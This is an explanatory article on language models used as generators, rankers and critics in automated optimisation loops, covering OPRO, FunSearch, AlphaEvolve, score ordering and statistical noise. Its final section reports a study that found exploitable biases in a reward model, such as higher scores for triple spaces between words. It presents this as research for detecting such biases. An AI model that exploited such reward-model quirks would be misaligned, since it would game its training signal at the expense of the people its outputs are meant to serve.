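# Language models as rankers and critics in automated optimisation

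## The loop of generating, scoring and revising

Automated optimisation with language models improves a text by trial and error. The text can be a prompt, a computer program, the written formula of a molecule or a test case for software, and each version tried is a *candidate*. A large language model writes some of the candidates, and a test scores every candidate. The candidates and scores then go back to a language model, whose output shapes the next batch, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out. The method needs no formula linking a candidate's wording to its score, so people use it for prompts and code, where nobody has one.

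### Two rounds of a small search

One use of this loop is to search for an instruction that helps a language model solve school maths problems. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-L model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with each of the ten instructions below. The counts are those accuracies scaled down to 50 questions. The two rounds are only illustrative and do not follow the order of a real run.

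| Round | Instruction | Correct out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer is | 17 |
| 1 | Let's work together to solve this problem step by step. | 25 |
| 1 | Let's solve the problem. | 30 |
| 1 | Let's think carefully about the problem and solve it together. | 32 |
| 1 | Let's think step by step. | 36 |
| 2 | Here you go: | 31 |
| 2 | Let's break it down! | 36 |
| 2 | Let's calculate our way to the solution! | 37 |
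| 2 | Let's do it: | 38 |
| 2 | Let's do the math! | 39 |

In round one, a script tests the first five instructions on the same 50 questions, counts the right answers and sorts the instructions by score. "Let's think step by step." scores highest, with 36 right answers, so it becomes the *incumbent*, the best candidate so far. The script then puts all five instructions and their scores into a prompt, adds a few sample problems, and asks a language model for five new instructions that should score higher.

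Round two tests those five on the same questions. "Here you go:" gets 31 and is dropped. Three of the others beat the incumbent, and "Let's do the math!" takes its place with 39. The next prompt contains the best of all ten, the model writes five more, and the loop repeats. With only 50 questions, luck typically changes a count by about three, which is the new incumbent's entire lead. At the end, a careful experimenter therefore runs the winner on a *held-out set* of questions that weren't used in the search.

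The language model that wrote the new instructions is the *generator*. The 50 questions, their answer key and the script that counts correct answers form the *scorer*. Many searches also use a *ranker* or a *critic*, but the example had neither.

| Part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | The task, earlier candidates, usually their scores, sometimes a critique | New candidates |
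| Scorer | One candidate | A number, sometimes with error messages or logs |
| Ranker | Two or more candidates | An order of quality |
| Critic | Candidates and whatever the search knows about them | A critique: text about what is wrong or what to try next |

The incumbent is the stored record of the best candidate tested so far. The loop compares each newly tested candidate with the incumbent and keeps the better one. The generator, ranker and critic are all language models, and one model may fill all three roles, even in a single call. In the experiments in *The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one call per round both assesses the results so far and names the next candidate to test.

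### Explaining, ranking and criticising

Apart from writing candidates, the model can do three jobs in this loop, and they differ in what it has to go on.

The model can explain why some candidates in a batch scored higher than others. For the table above, the explanation might be that instructions about working together score low and instructions that point towards calculation score high. This claim is about existing results, so anyone can check it against the scores, though with ten candidates many false claims would fit too. Yang and colleagues left this step implicit, and their generator produced new instructions directly from the sorted list. In their conclusion, they proposed asking explicitly for a summary of the features that separate good prompts from bad ones.

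A language model can rank a batch of candidates that have no scores. For example, an instruction for writing letters of condolence can't be tested against an answer key, as one for solving maths problems can. A model can instead read the letters that each candidate instruction produces and rank them, and the search then keeps the instructions whose letters it ranks highest. A model used in place of a scorer in this way is called a *judge*, and its mistakes directly affect which candidates are kept.

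A language model can also write criticism for the next round, such as "the answers begin before any calculation; ask for each quantity first". *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt optimiser built around such criticism. The system runs a prompt on a small batch of tasks and collects the model's reasoning, its outputs, the scores and any text that the evaluation produced. A language model uses this record to identify which part of the prompt is at fault and rewrite it. The new prompt enters the pool of candidates only if it scores better than its parent on the same batch.

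An explanation becomes criticism once the generator receives it, so the two are not sharply distinct. In practice, they differ in how they can be checked, because criticism is a prediction about candidates not yet written. Existing scores can support that prediction but cannot confirm or refute it.

### What a score leaves out

With the prompt "Let's solve the problem.", the model answered 30 of 50 questions correctly. The 20 failures might be arithmetic slips, misread questions, or answers given without any working. Each calls for a different repair, but the score would be 30 in every case. A score out of 50 has 51 possible values, so it carries less than six bits of information, and a verdict that one candidate beats another carries only one.

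Comparing scores across candidates helps, but it can mislead, because the scores of two instructions may not predict the score of an instruction that combines them. Yang and colleagues report 71.8% for "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% for "Let's solve the problem together.", but only 49.4% for "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which merges the two.

Nie, Kolobov and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*, use a cup of coffee to distinguish kinds of feedback. A rating gives only a score. A complaint that the temperature is not quite right identifies which of temperature, acidity, roast, sweetness and cream to change, but not whether to heat or cool the coffee. "This coffee is too hot for me" also gives the direction. Nie and colleagues compare this last kind to a gradient, the quantity that shows which way a numerical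 optimiser should move.

Often the detail missing from a score is available, but the search discards it. For example, a compiler prints the line on which a program failed, but the evaluation reduces the result to a reward of zero. Agrawal and colleagues keep the compiler's message and give it to the model. *optimize_anything* (2026), a general interface for optimising text of any kind, is designed so that its evaluator can return error messages, profiler summaries or written critiques along with a score. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) attaches written feedback to every judgement of which of two candidates is better.

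Adding more text to the generator's prompt does not always give it more guidance. Yang and colleagues tried including problems that the model had got wrong instead of randomly chosen ones, and the results were about the same. They suggested that the generator could not work out the cause of the failures from the failed cases alone. If so, the diagnosis has to come from elsewhere, and a critic could provide it. The experiment used generators from 2023, and a stronger model may well learn more from the same cases without a diagnosis.

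### From OPRO to AlphaEvolve

Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind named their loop OPRO, for "Optimization by PROmpting". Its prompt holds the 20 best instructions found so far with their scores, sorted from worst to best, plus three sample problems. At each step the generator receives this prompt eight times and writes eight new instructions. The scorer runs each one on 3.5% of the GSM8K training problems, about 260 questions. One search produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step.", which reached 80.2% on the test problems, compared with 71.8% for the best human-written instruction.

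They also tested whether the loop itself helped. For comparison, the generator wrote 50 instructions in a single step, without seeing how earlier attempts had done. None of the 50 beat the starting instruction, which scored 60.8% on the test problems. By its fifth step, after about 40 candidates, the looped search had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%. The feedback therefore helped, and separate experiments found that the order of the list and the presence of the scores both mattered. All of this work used PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is out of date as evidence of what models can do.

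Later in 2023 the same laboratory applied the idea to programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, in which a person writes an evaluator and a program skeleton, and the search rewrites one function inside the skeleton. The evaluator runs every new program, discards those that crash, run too long or return invalid output, and stores the rest in a database. For the next prompt, the system draws two stored programs, favouring those with high scores, and adds the suffix "v0" to the weaker one and "v1" to the stronger. The prompt ends with the header of a function marked "v2", which the model completes. Only the suffixes indicate that each version should improve on the last.

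To keep the search from settling on one idea too early, FunSearch divides its database into separate populations, or islands, and periodically wipes the worse half and restarts them from the best programs on the other islands. Its results took on the order of a million samples. One result was a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line (a "cap set"), larger than any previously known.

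AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) compare it with FunSearch in *AlphaEvolve*. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language. Its prompts can include scores, program outputs, background papers and human advice, while FunSearch's contained little beyond earlier programs. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples instead of the millions FunSearch used, and unlike FunSearch it benefits from larger models. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's method in that setting in 56 years.

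The scorer remained central throughout. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to mathematics, describes the evolutionary process as having two main components, a generator and an evaluator. AlphaEvolve can optionally use separate language model calls to grade or veto candidates on qualities that are hard to assess with a program, such as the simplicity of a solution.

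The loop's results also depend on which model writes the candidates. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran a simple version of the loop with 15 models on eight tasks, including prompt writing, route planning and program design. Every model had the same starting candidates, selection rule and budget. Models that solved the tasks equally well in a single attempt often had very different results after 30 rounds. The models that did well in the loop made frequent small improvements and stayed close to what already worked. The novelty of a model's candidates did not predict its final result. The models were mostly from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking of particular models is out of date, but the overall pattern may well still hold.

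### Present uses

Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers on July 9, 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, write that a customer has to supply a first program, with the parts open to change marked, and an evaluator that tests and scores each new version. The payments company Klarna doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines after a search through nearly 6,000 candidate programs. The retailer Coolblue cut the error of its demand forecasts by more than 5% in 200 iterations. Oak Ridge National Laboratory runs the loop on its Frontier supercomputer, which compiles and tests each candidate on its own processors.

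Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, adds results for DNA sequencing and electricity grids. In DNA sequencing, the search led to 30% fewer errors in detecting variants. For grids, it raised the share of power-flow problems for which a neural network finds a workable solution, from 14% to over 88%. Google also regularly uses the system in designing its own AI chips.

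These budgets are small next to FunSearch's million samples. When a search is limited to 200 attempts, good advice about where to look matters more, because each attempt wasted on bad advice uses up a larger share of the total.

### Candidates face a test, critiques usually do not

Du and colleagues point out that generators and critics fail in different ways. A weak candidate gets a low score and the search drops it. In the example, testing "Here you go:" used 50 test questions and did no further damage. The search typically doesn't score or filter critiques, yet each one influences every later candidate.

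Suppose a critic had read the results of round one and written that friendly, cooperative wording works best. The generator would then produce five variations on solving the problem together, which would score around 30. The best score would stay at 36 because the search keeps its best candidate, but 250 model answers would have been used to test weaker prompts, and the search would not have found "Let's do the math!" If the critique stayed in the prompt, the same thing would happen in round three. Du and colleagues measured losses of this kind, including searches that ended with worse results than random choice.

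Some designs test critiques indirectly. Agrawal and colleagues admit a rewritten prompt only when its score rises, so a bad diagnosis usually wastes only one small batch. This tests the diagnosis only loosely, because a rewrite can fail despite good advice or succeed by luck despite bad advice. AlphaEvolve goes further with an option that evolves the model's own suggestions for the prompt in a separate database, much as it evolves programs.

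Protecting good candidates depends on a sound scorer. When a language model judges which candidate is better, a worse candidate can replace a better incumbent, and the search has no independent score that would reveal the mistake.

Measuring what a critic contributes requires a *no-critic baseline*, which is the same search run with the same budget but without the critic. Du and colleagues found that existing evaluations rarely use this comparison to check whether the critic does harm.

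## The order of candidates and whether their scores are shown

A language model can learn from earlier candidates only if the program running the search includes them in the prompt. The program also controls their order and whether each appears with its score. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, both choices affected how well the search did.

Sorting candidates by score reveals their ranking even when the scores are hidden, so the choice of order overlaps with the choice of whether to show scores. A search can sort the candidates with or without printing their scores, or shuffle them and print the scores. If it shuffles them and prints no scores, the model receives at most the information that these candidates were good enough to keep.

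### Sorting from worst to best

*Pre-sorting* means ordering the candidates by score before the model reads them. Yang and colleagues list them from lowest score to highest, and state in the prompt that the order is ascending and that higher scores are better. In the first round of the example search, "The answer is" (17 out of 50) would come first and "Let's think step by step." (36) would come last.

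One reason to sort the candidates by score beforehand is that a program can do it easily, whereas a language model is prone to errors. To find the best of 20 shuffled candidates, the model has to compare 20 scores and remember which text each belongs to. Sorting also makes trends easier to see, such as when the instructions that mention calculation all appear near the end of the list.

EvoLLM, the system in *Large Language Models As Evolution Strategies* (Lange, Tian and Tang, 2024), depends heavily on such trends. It searches for the numbers that minimise a mathematical function. The prompt lists rows of numbers, each row better than the one above, and the model writes the next row. FunSearch's "v0, v1, v2" labels worked in a similar way.

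The remaining reason is the *recency effect*, in which text near the end of a prompt has more influence on what a model writes next. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that this explains their own results, citing earlier work in which models tended to repeat words from the end of the prompt. If the best candidate comes last, the generator's new candidates tend to resemble it.

A list sorted from best to worst spares the model as many comparisons as one sorted from worst to best and shows the same trend, so on those grounds it should work equally well. If recency matters, it should do worse, because the weakest candidate comes last, where it has the most influence.

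### What the ordering tests found

Yang and colleagues compared ascending, descending and random order on the GSM8K maths problems and a reasoning task about sport, running every version three times. PaLM 2-L wrote the instructions, and a smaller Google model, text-bison, answered the questions. On both tasks, accuracy improved faster and ended higher with ascending order.

All three versions of the prompt included the scores, so they contained the same information. Ascending order also beat descending order, which suggests that position itself mattered, as the recency hypothesis predicts. But the model may instead have been continuing the trend in the list, proposing better candidates after an improving series and worse ones after a worsening series. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it had only three runs per version.

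Lange and colleagues found a similar effect with numbers instead of text. They tested their method, EvoLLM, with GPT-4 and a small PaLM 2 model on two standard test functions, with five runs each. Shuffling the rows and the solutions within them made the results substantially worse, while choosing at random which earlier solutions to include made little difference. This result may not apply fully to prompts and programs, because the model's task in EvoLLM is to continue a numerical pattern, which shuffling destroys.

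The models in these ordering tests all date from 2023. A current model can probably find the highest of 20 scores wherever it appears in the list, so sorting may well help less now. But sorting takes almost no effort, so putting the best candidate last is still a sensible default.

### Too much weight on the last candidate

A generator that favours the best candidate can end up copying it. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) saw this in *Promptbreeder*, a system that evolves prompts. In preliminary experiments, their model tended to write new prompts that resembled the last, highest-scoring entries in the list. They kept the ascending order but told the model that the list was in descending order, so that it would also pay attention to the weaker entries near the top. They report that this false label seemed to make the new prompts more varied, but they give no measurements.

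The trick relies on hiding the scores, since they would contradict the label. It also relies on the model giving the label limited weight. A model that followed the label literally would imitate the worst candidates, which may be a danger with newer models that follow instructions more closely.

*SEE* (2024), another prompt optimiser, uses the same false label in one of its operations. In another operation, it shuffles the candidates so that their positions don't depend on their scores. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) gives another reason to shuffle. A random order suggests to the model that the list has no order, and accidental patterns are less likely to mislead the model when the list is longer.

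Yang and colleagues instead get variety from the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Their generator often repeated one instruction for tens of steps at low temperatures, and more often ignored the earlier candidates at high temperatures.

A model can also misread a sorted list when lower scores are better, as with the length of a delivery route. *Meta-Prompt Optimization for LLM-Based Sequential Decision Making* (2025) describes a model that had to rephrase task descriptions written for OPRO. The descriptions used "descending order" to mean that the numbers fell and the solutions improved, but the model frequently took it to mean that the solutions got worse. Adding a sentence that explained the phrase fixed the problem. A prompt should state which end of the list is better, not just whether the numbers rise or fall.

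### The case for leaving scores out

Once the candidates are in order, the search could leave out their scores. A ranking stays the same under any change of scale that preserves the order from best to worst, so it doesn't matter whether the scorer reports 72% accuracy, 28% errors or some logarithm of either. A model can still interpret "second out of ten" when it can't tell what counts as a good value on an unfamiliar measure.

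Hiding scores also removes false precision. A script can print 71.83% when the test only supports "around 70%", and a model may treat the decimals as meaningful. The model may also anchor on a score, for instance by assuming 90% is near the maximum and making only tiny changes from then on.

Fernando and colleagues hid the scores in Promptbreeder because, they write, their model "did not understand these fitness values" in preliminary experiments and copied entries from the list. They published no data on this, noted that other researchers had found the opposite, and left the question for later work.

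The main drawback of a ranking without scores is that it hides how far apart the candidates are. It also reduces several measurements to one order. *RankEvolve* (2026) describes a search for programs that retrieve documents. The fitness score combines two measures of retrieval quality, but the model also receives the results for each dataset and the running time. These details, which a ranking by fitness would omit, can show that a program does well on one collection and badly on another, or that it is accurate but slow.

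*Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) gives a similar example with programs that retrieve documents and then reorder them. Its evaluator measures the final ranking and calculates the best ranking possible with the retrieved documents. If a program's ranking is already close to the best possible, better reordering can't help much and the retrieval step needs improvement.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no method for training models on human preferences can reliably find the model people would like best if it learns only which of two responses they prefer. This is because such data doesn't show whether fixing a factual error on one prompt is worth more than improving the style on another. The setting is different, but a search that has to trade one kind of improvement against another faces the same difficulty.

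### What happened when researchers hid the scores

In a separate experiment with the same models and tasks, Yang and colleagues kept the ascending order and varied only how the scores appeared. One version rounded accuracy to whole percentages, another grouped it into 20 buckets, each five points wide, and a third showed no scores. The searches did worse without scores, even though the order was the same. Yang and colleagues think the scores helped the generator judge how much better the best instructions were and write new ones more like them.

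Lange and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse without fitness information, and concluded that the effect can differ between models. Their experiment is harder to interpret than OPRO's because EvoLLM's prompt also ends with a target score for the new solution. They treated the scores and the target as one design choice, so part of the drop in performance may have come from the missing target.

The most substantial evidence on the other side comes from *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It describes HERO, an optimiser that never shows the model a score. The model receives the task description and the current program, and proposes several small edits that don't overlap. A script then tests combinations of these edits and keeps the best one.

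Unlike HERO, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve show the model earlier programs with their scores. Experiments compared the three methods on writing programs that play Othello and Battleship. With Alibaba's Qwen-Plus as the generator, HERO averaged 0.61 over four versions of the games, against 0.36 for OpenEvolve and 0.33 for ShinkaEvolve. HERO won 85% of games against the harder Othello opponent, while no other method won more than 15%. It also had the highest average with DeepSeek-v3.2 and with Kimi K2.

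HERO's results show that a search can do very well without showing scores to the model, but hiding them may not be the reason, because HERO also selects edits differently. When Fu and colleagues removed the step that tests combinations, the average fell by 0.15, to about 0.46, which is still above both rivals. This suggests that hiding scores may have helped, but other differences remained. HERO also withholds the earlier programs, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether a ranked list works better without scores than with them.

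Two further experiments come closer to isolating the effect of feedback. Adding example programs to HERO's prompt lowered its average from 0.61 to 0.55. When Fu and colleagues removed the examples that carry score information from OpenEvolve's prompt, its performance hardly changed, though they give no figures. Both experiments changed which programs were in the prompt, so neither tests the effect of the scores alone.

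Fu and colleagues also prove that a finite list of scores can't determine which of two untested candidates is better. They assume that any relation between candidates and scores is possible, including one in which near-identical programs have unrelated scores. They acknowledge that the result fails if similar candidates tend to score similarly, which most searches of this kind take for granted. A ranking also contains no more information than the scores behind it, so if the argument worked, it would count against showing the model any record of results, sorted or not.

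They acknowledge that scores may be a model's only source of direction when it knows little about a task beforehand. This could explain some of the disagreement, since a model that already knows good Othello strategy has less to learn from a list of results than one looking for an odd phrase that happens to suit PaLM 2-L.

The benefit of hiding scores is still a hypothesis, since there seems to be no published test in which hiding them, with everything else unchanged, improved a search's final result. The direct evidence favours showing them, but it comes from old models and a handful of tasks.

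### What a four-point gap is worth

Suppose instruction A gets 36 of 50 questions right and instruction B gets 34. Their scores are 72% and 68%, a gap of four points. If a fresh set of 50 questions came from the same source, both scores would probably change. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

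This gives 6.3 points for A and 6.6 for B. If the two instructions faced separate sets of questions, the standard error of the *difference* is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{50} + \frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{50}} \approx 0.092$$

or about 9 points, more than twice the gap. Two instructions that both had a true accuracy of 70% would differ by four points or more in about three comparisons out of four. To bring the standard error down to two points, so that a four-point gap began to stand out, each instruction would need about 1,050 questions.

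Testing both instructions on the same 50 questions usually helps, because neither gets an easier set. If A and B do equally well on 44 questions, A alone is right on four and B alone is right on two, the standard error of the difference falls to about 5 points. But only six questions distinguish A from B, and six tosses of a fair coin could easily split four to two.

A model shown scores of 72% for instruction A and 68% for instruction B may treat the gap as meaningful and look for what makes A better. Showing only the ranking doesn't solve this, because nothing in it indicates that the order could easily have been reversed. If a third instruction, C, scored 34%, the ranking also wouldn't show that C was far behind the other two.

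A noisy test can usually separate a clearly good program from a clearly bad one, but it does much worse with close rivals, which make up most of the remaining candidates late in a search. A search that always keeps the top score also tends to pick lucky candidates. Fu and colleagues reduced the number of Othello games used to compare combinations of edits, because the full evaluation takes 1,000 games per candidate. With only a handful of games, the final programs did worse on the test, but a modest number was enough to reach nearly full strength.

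*AdaEva* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the results so far to decide how long to test each candidate. Its searches design algorithms and run them on a shared set of problem instances. In one version of the method, every candidate starts with five instances. The system then adds one instance at a time and drops a candidate once a statistical test shows it is worse than its competitors. If the test shows no clear difference, every candidate stays in.

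They tried this in 14 combinations of search system, benchmark and model, with equal evaluation budgets. The method had the best average rank on new instances in eight of them, and no fixed number of instances worked well in all 14. Candidates needed only seven instances on average for a bin-packing problem in which every instance ranked them in the same order, but 23 for BBOB, a varied collection of mathematical functions. The right amount of testing therefore depends on how similarly the instances rank the candidates, as well as on how many instances there are.

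### Buckets, tiers and error bars

Several formats fall between exact scores and a bare ranking. The table applies them to the three instructions above.

| Format | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 72% | 68% | 34% |
| Rank only | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Five-point buckets | 70–75% | 65–70% | 30–35% |
| Twenty-point buckets | 60–80% | 60–80% | 20–40% |
| Score with standard error | 72 ± 6% | 68 ± 7% | 34 ± 7% |

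Twenty-point buckets give the most accurate impression here, that A and B are about equal and C is much worse. Five-point buckets still separate A from B, and ten-point buckets would too, because the boundary at 70% falls between them. Any fixed boundary can separate nearly equal candidates. Wide buckets also hide real progress late in a search, when all the good candidates fall in the same bucket.

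A reasonable bucket for scores is about as wide as the noise in them. In Yang and colleagues' GSM8K searches, each score came from about 260 questions, so its standard error was around 3 points. Five-point buckets would lose little real information there, and whole percentages are already finer than the test can reliably measure.

Long numbers can also make results worse, which is another reason to round. Lange and colleagues varied the number of steps into which EvoLLM divided the range of possible solutions. With PaLM 2 models, results on one of two functions improved up to 1,000 steps and got worse at 10,000. They blame the tokeniser, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads, because it splits long numbers into a varying number of pieces. The numbers in this test described the candidates, not their scores, and newer models may handle long numbers better.

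Tiers group candidates by rank. *EvoGens* (2026), a system that searches for research ideas, divides its ranked ideas into three tiers. It refines the top ideas using closely related literature, explores more widely from the middle ones and changes the bottom ones radically. Order within a tier has no effect, which suits rough scores. But because the tiers are defined by rank, the bottom tier always has members. If ten ideas are equally good, the system still changes some of them radically, even though they are no worse than the others.

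Adding error bars gives the model both the score and a measure of its reliability. In principle this is the best of these formats, provided the model uses the extra information properly. The little evidence there is isn't encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues tried a prompt that allowed for scores based on only some of the instances. It brought no consistent advantage, and on BBOB the resulting algorithms were 15% worse than with the ordinary prompt.

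That figure needs caution because results on BBOB were sensitive to many settings, and several unrelated changes to the method made them worse by 15% to 21%. The prompt also described partial testing in general, which is different from giving each score its own margin of error. The main experiments worked well without any such warning in the prompt. They accounted for partial testing in the rule that decides which candidates survive, which may be the better approach for a search with a sound scorer.

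### Scores from different tests

All these formats depend on the scores in a list being comparable. The scores may not be comparable if the scorer changes during the search, for example because someone adds harder questions or replaces a reward model.

*MALLM-GAN* (Ling, Jiang and Kim, 2024) uses a scorer that keeps changing. One language model writes artificial table data, such as patient records, from a written description of how the data arise. A classifier learns to tell the artificial records from real ones, and its accuracy is the description's score, where lower is better. A second language model reads earlier descriptions with their scores and writes an improved one. Because the classifier keeps learning, descriptions from early rounds were scored by a weaker classifier.

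Ling and colleagues run the stored records from every earlier description through the current classifier before they sort the list, so that the same classifier scores every description. Suppose, for example, that an early classifier detects the artificial records from an old description with 60% accuracy, and a later one detects those from a new description with 70%. If the later classifier would detect the old records with 80% accuracy, the new description is better, but the original scores would rank it lower. Rescoring takes little computation, because the language model doesn't have to generate the old records again.

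The problem is milder when the scorer stays the same but the questions vary. Promptbreeder tests each prompt on a new random batch of 100 questions, and some batches are easier than others. Yang and colleagues use one fixed subset for the whole search, which makes the comparison fairer but lets the search adapt to the quirks of those questions.

When re-scoring every candidate is impractical, a search can at least re-score the incumbent and the candidates that will appear in the next prompt. Omitting the scores from the prompt leaves the ranking with the same errors from mixing old and new scores, and makes them harder for a person reading the prompt to spot.

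## Finding what separates strong candidates from weak ones

When the scores in a batch are comparable, a language model can read the candidates and suggest why some did better than others. Its answer is usually a list of features, such as "mentions calculation", and implies that each feature raises the score. The list takes one model call to produce but far more work to check, because an explanation can fit every candidate in the batch and still be wrong.

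### Five steps from a batch to a tested feature

A careful version of the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a batch with contrast. It needs both strong and weak candidates, which should otherwise be as alike as possible. If every instruction in the batch scores about 36 out of 50, most of the differences in score are noise.
2. Ask the model for features that are commoner among the high scorers. Each feature should be concrete enough that a reader can decide whether a candidate has it, and small enough that an editor can add or remove it without rewriting the rest.
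3. Merge duplicates. "Mentions calculation" and "uses mathematical words" are nearly the same claim, and testing both wastes budget.
4. Add the feature to candidates that lack it, or remove it from those that have it, and compare the scores before and after. This is a *counterfactual test*.
5. Keep the features that still affect the score on data that played no part in the search.

The ten maths instructions from the example search show why the last two steps are needed. One rule perfectly separates the five best from the five worst: a good instruction begins with "Let's" and doesn't contain the word "problem". It's hard to see why this would improve arithmetic. A counterfactual test would add the word "problem" to "Let's think step by step." and measure the accuracy again. New data already counts against the rule, since the best instruction in Yang and colleagues' experiments, "Take a deep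 breath and work on this problem step-by-step.", contains "problem" and doesn't begin with "Let's".

Editing candidates and testing on new data catch different mistakes. Suppose a strong generator wrote half of the prompts in a search and tends to use exclamation marks. Exclamation marks would then predict high scores in every new batch, although adding one to a weak prompt would not raise its score.

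Some systems use the explanations without testing them. *When Designs Explain Themselves* (Siek, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for car shapes with low air resistance. A language model receives an image of each shape with its predicted drag, and writes a "report card" on the strengths and weaknesses of the front, body and rear. In one version, it then draws general patterns from the cards of the best designs. In the lineage the paper traces, the drag coefficient fell from 0.172 to 0.118 in two generations. But looking only at the best designs can't show what sets them apart, because a feature such as a tapered nose may be just as common among the worst. The searches with report cards also needed more generations to converge than the ordinary search. Siek and colleagues attribute this to the program that turns text into shapes, which handles detailed descriptions poorly.

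### How often chance produces a perfect explanation

Suppose a batch has ten candidates, and a feature is present in each with probability one half, regardless of quality. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally likely patterns of presence and absence. In two of them the feature splits the top five from the bottom five perfectly, because it is either in all of the strong candidates and none of the weak ones or the reverse. With 200 independent features of this kind, the chance that at least one makes a perfect split is

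$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2}{1024}\right)^{200} \approx 0.32$$

Even when no feature affects quality, a perfect explanation turns up in about a third of batches. That rises to 99% if the explanation may have one exception among the ten candidates. If only features of the strong candidates count and no exceptions are allowed, the figure is 18%.

Real features overlap and few are present exactly half the time, so these numbers are only a guide. They may well be too low for a language model, which can combine features, as in the rule about "Let's" and "problem". With a larger batch of 20 candidates, the chance that one of the 200 features splits the top ten from the bottom ten falls to about 1 in 2,600.

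A model that has to name a difference will generally name one, even if none exists. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, show how to filter out the false ones. They compare a language model before and after a change. GPT-5 reads about 20 responses from each version and describes how they differ. A second model then sees new responses one at a time, without being told their source, and uses the description to rate which version each response fits better. A statistical test checks whether these ratings are better than guessing, and a correction limits false discoveries to about 5% of the accepted differences.

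One comparison involved a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, GPT-5 wrote 135 descriptions of how this model differed from the original, and none passed the test. On the same prompts, about 108 of 135 descriptions passed for a model trained on another model's reasoning, a much larger change. The test needed 80 to 400 ratings per description.

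The same method would work for a scored search, with high and low scorers in place of the two models. It shows that a description predicts which group a new candidate belongs to. Pope and colleagues warn that it doesn't show why, and that descriptions that pass this test often combine several differences. Finding out which difference affects the score requires editing a candidate.

### A search for the biases of a reward model

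The fullest published example of all five steps comes from chatbot training. A *reward model* learns from people's choices between responses how to score any response, and developers use the scores to train language models. If it gives high scores for a feature people dislike, a chatbot may learn to produce that feature. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searched for such features in Skywork-V2-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time.

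The search has two objectives, both measured on pairs of responses to the same user request that differ, as far as possible, only in feature $A$. The bias strength is the average change in reward from adding the feature:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y_{\text{with }A}) - r(x, y_{\text{without }A})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the user's request, $y$ is a response and $r$ is the reward. The other measure, $J(A)$, is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with the feature, counting ties as half. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the judge and stands in for human opinion. A feature counts as a bias if $R(A)$ is above zero and $J(A)$ is below one half. An ordinary prompt search would need only $R$, because it looks for whatever raises the score.

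To get contrasting responses, Wang and colleagues sampled from six open models that ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They compared only responses to the same request, so that an easy request wouldn't make a response look better. They also ran a separate search for each of 20 topics, because the features that raise a reward model's score depend on the topic. Formatting a response as a list, for example, made almost no difference to the reward on a broad mixture of requests, but raised it by 2.3 points on requests for how-to guides.

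A language model then read each group of responses, sorted by reward. To direct it towards faults, the prompt reversed the scores, so that the responses with the highest rewards appeared to be the worst, and instructed it to find features of the low scorers. The prompt also didn't mention reward models, because the language model might otherwise have listed biases described in its training data. Another language model call merged features with similar meanings, which worked better than comparing their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning).

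For the counterfactual test, GPT-5-mini rewrote sampled responses to include each feature while changing as little else as possible. The search kept the features with the best combinations of high $R$ and low $J$, used a language model to generate four variations on each, and tested again. This loop evolved the list of features, using the responses only to test them.

### How the search found triple spaces

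The strangest result was that Skywork-V2-8B often gives higher scores to text with three spaces between words. The search found this feature in four steps, using prompts that asked for the assistant's opinion about politics.

| Step | Feature | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
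| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The lineage began because one of the sampled responses contained a typo. The original explanation was wrong, since adding typing errors lowered the reward, and its first variation was also wrong. Both probably survived because the judge rated them so poorly that they scored well on the second objective. A search that kept only features with a positive effect on reward might have ended this lineage at the start.

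A later check found no triple spaces in the sampled responses, so nobody could have found the feature by reading the batch more carefully. The search reached it after a false lead and three rounds of variation. The drop from 0.91 to 0.41 in the last step may be noise, since each step used at most 32 requests. On a larger set of unseen requests, triple spaces raised the reward by 1.00 to 1.27 points, depending on the rewriting model, but the judge preferred responses with triple spaces in only 2% of pairs.

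The effect also depends on the topic. Triple spaces raised the average reward in 13 of the 20 topics, with the largest gain (2.4 points) when users wanted support for a conspiracy theory. They lowered it in the other seven, including by 3.7 points for workplace emails. A feature found on one kind of task may therefore need retesting before anyone applies it to another.

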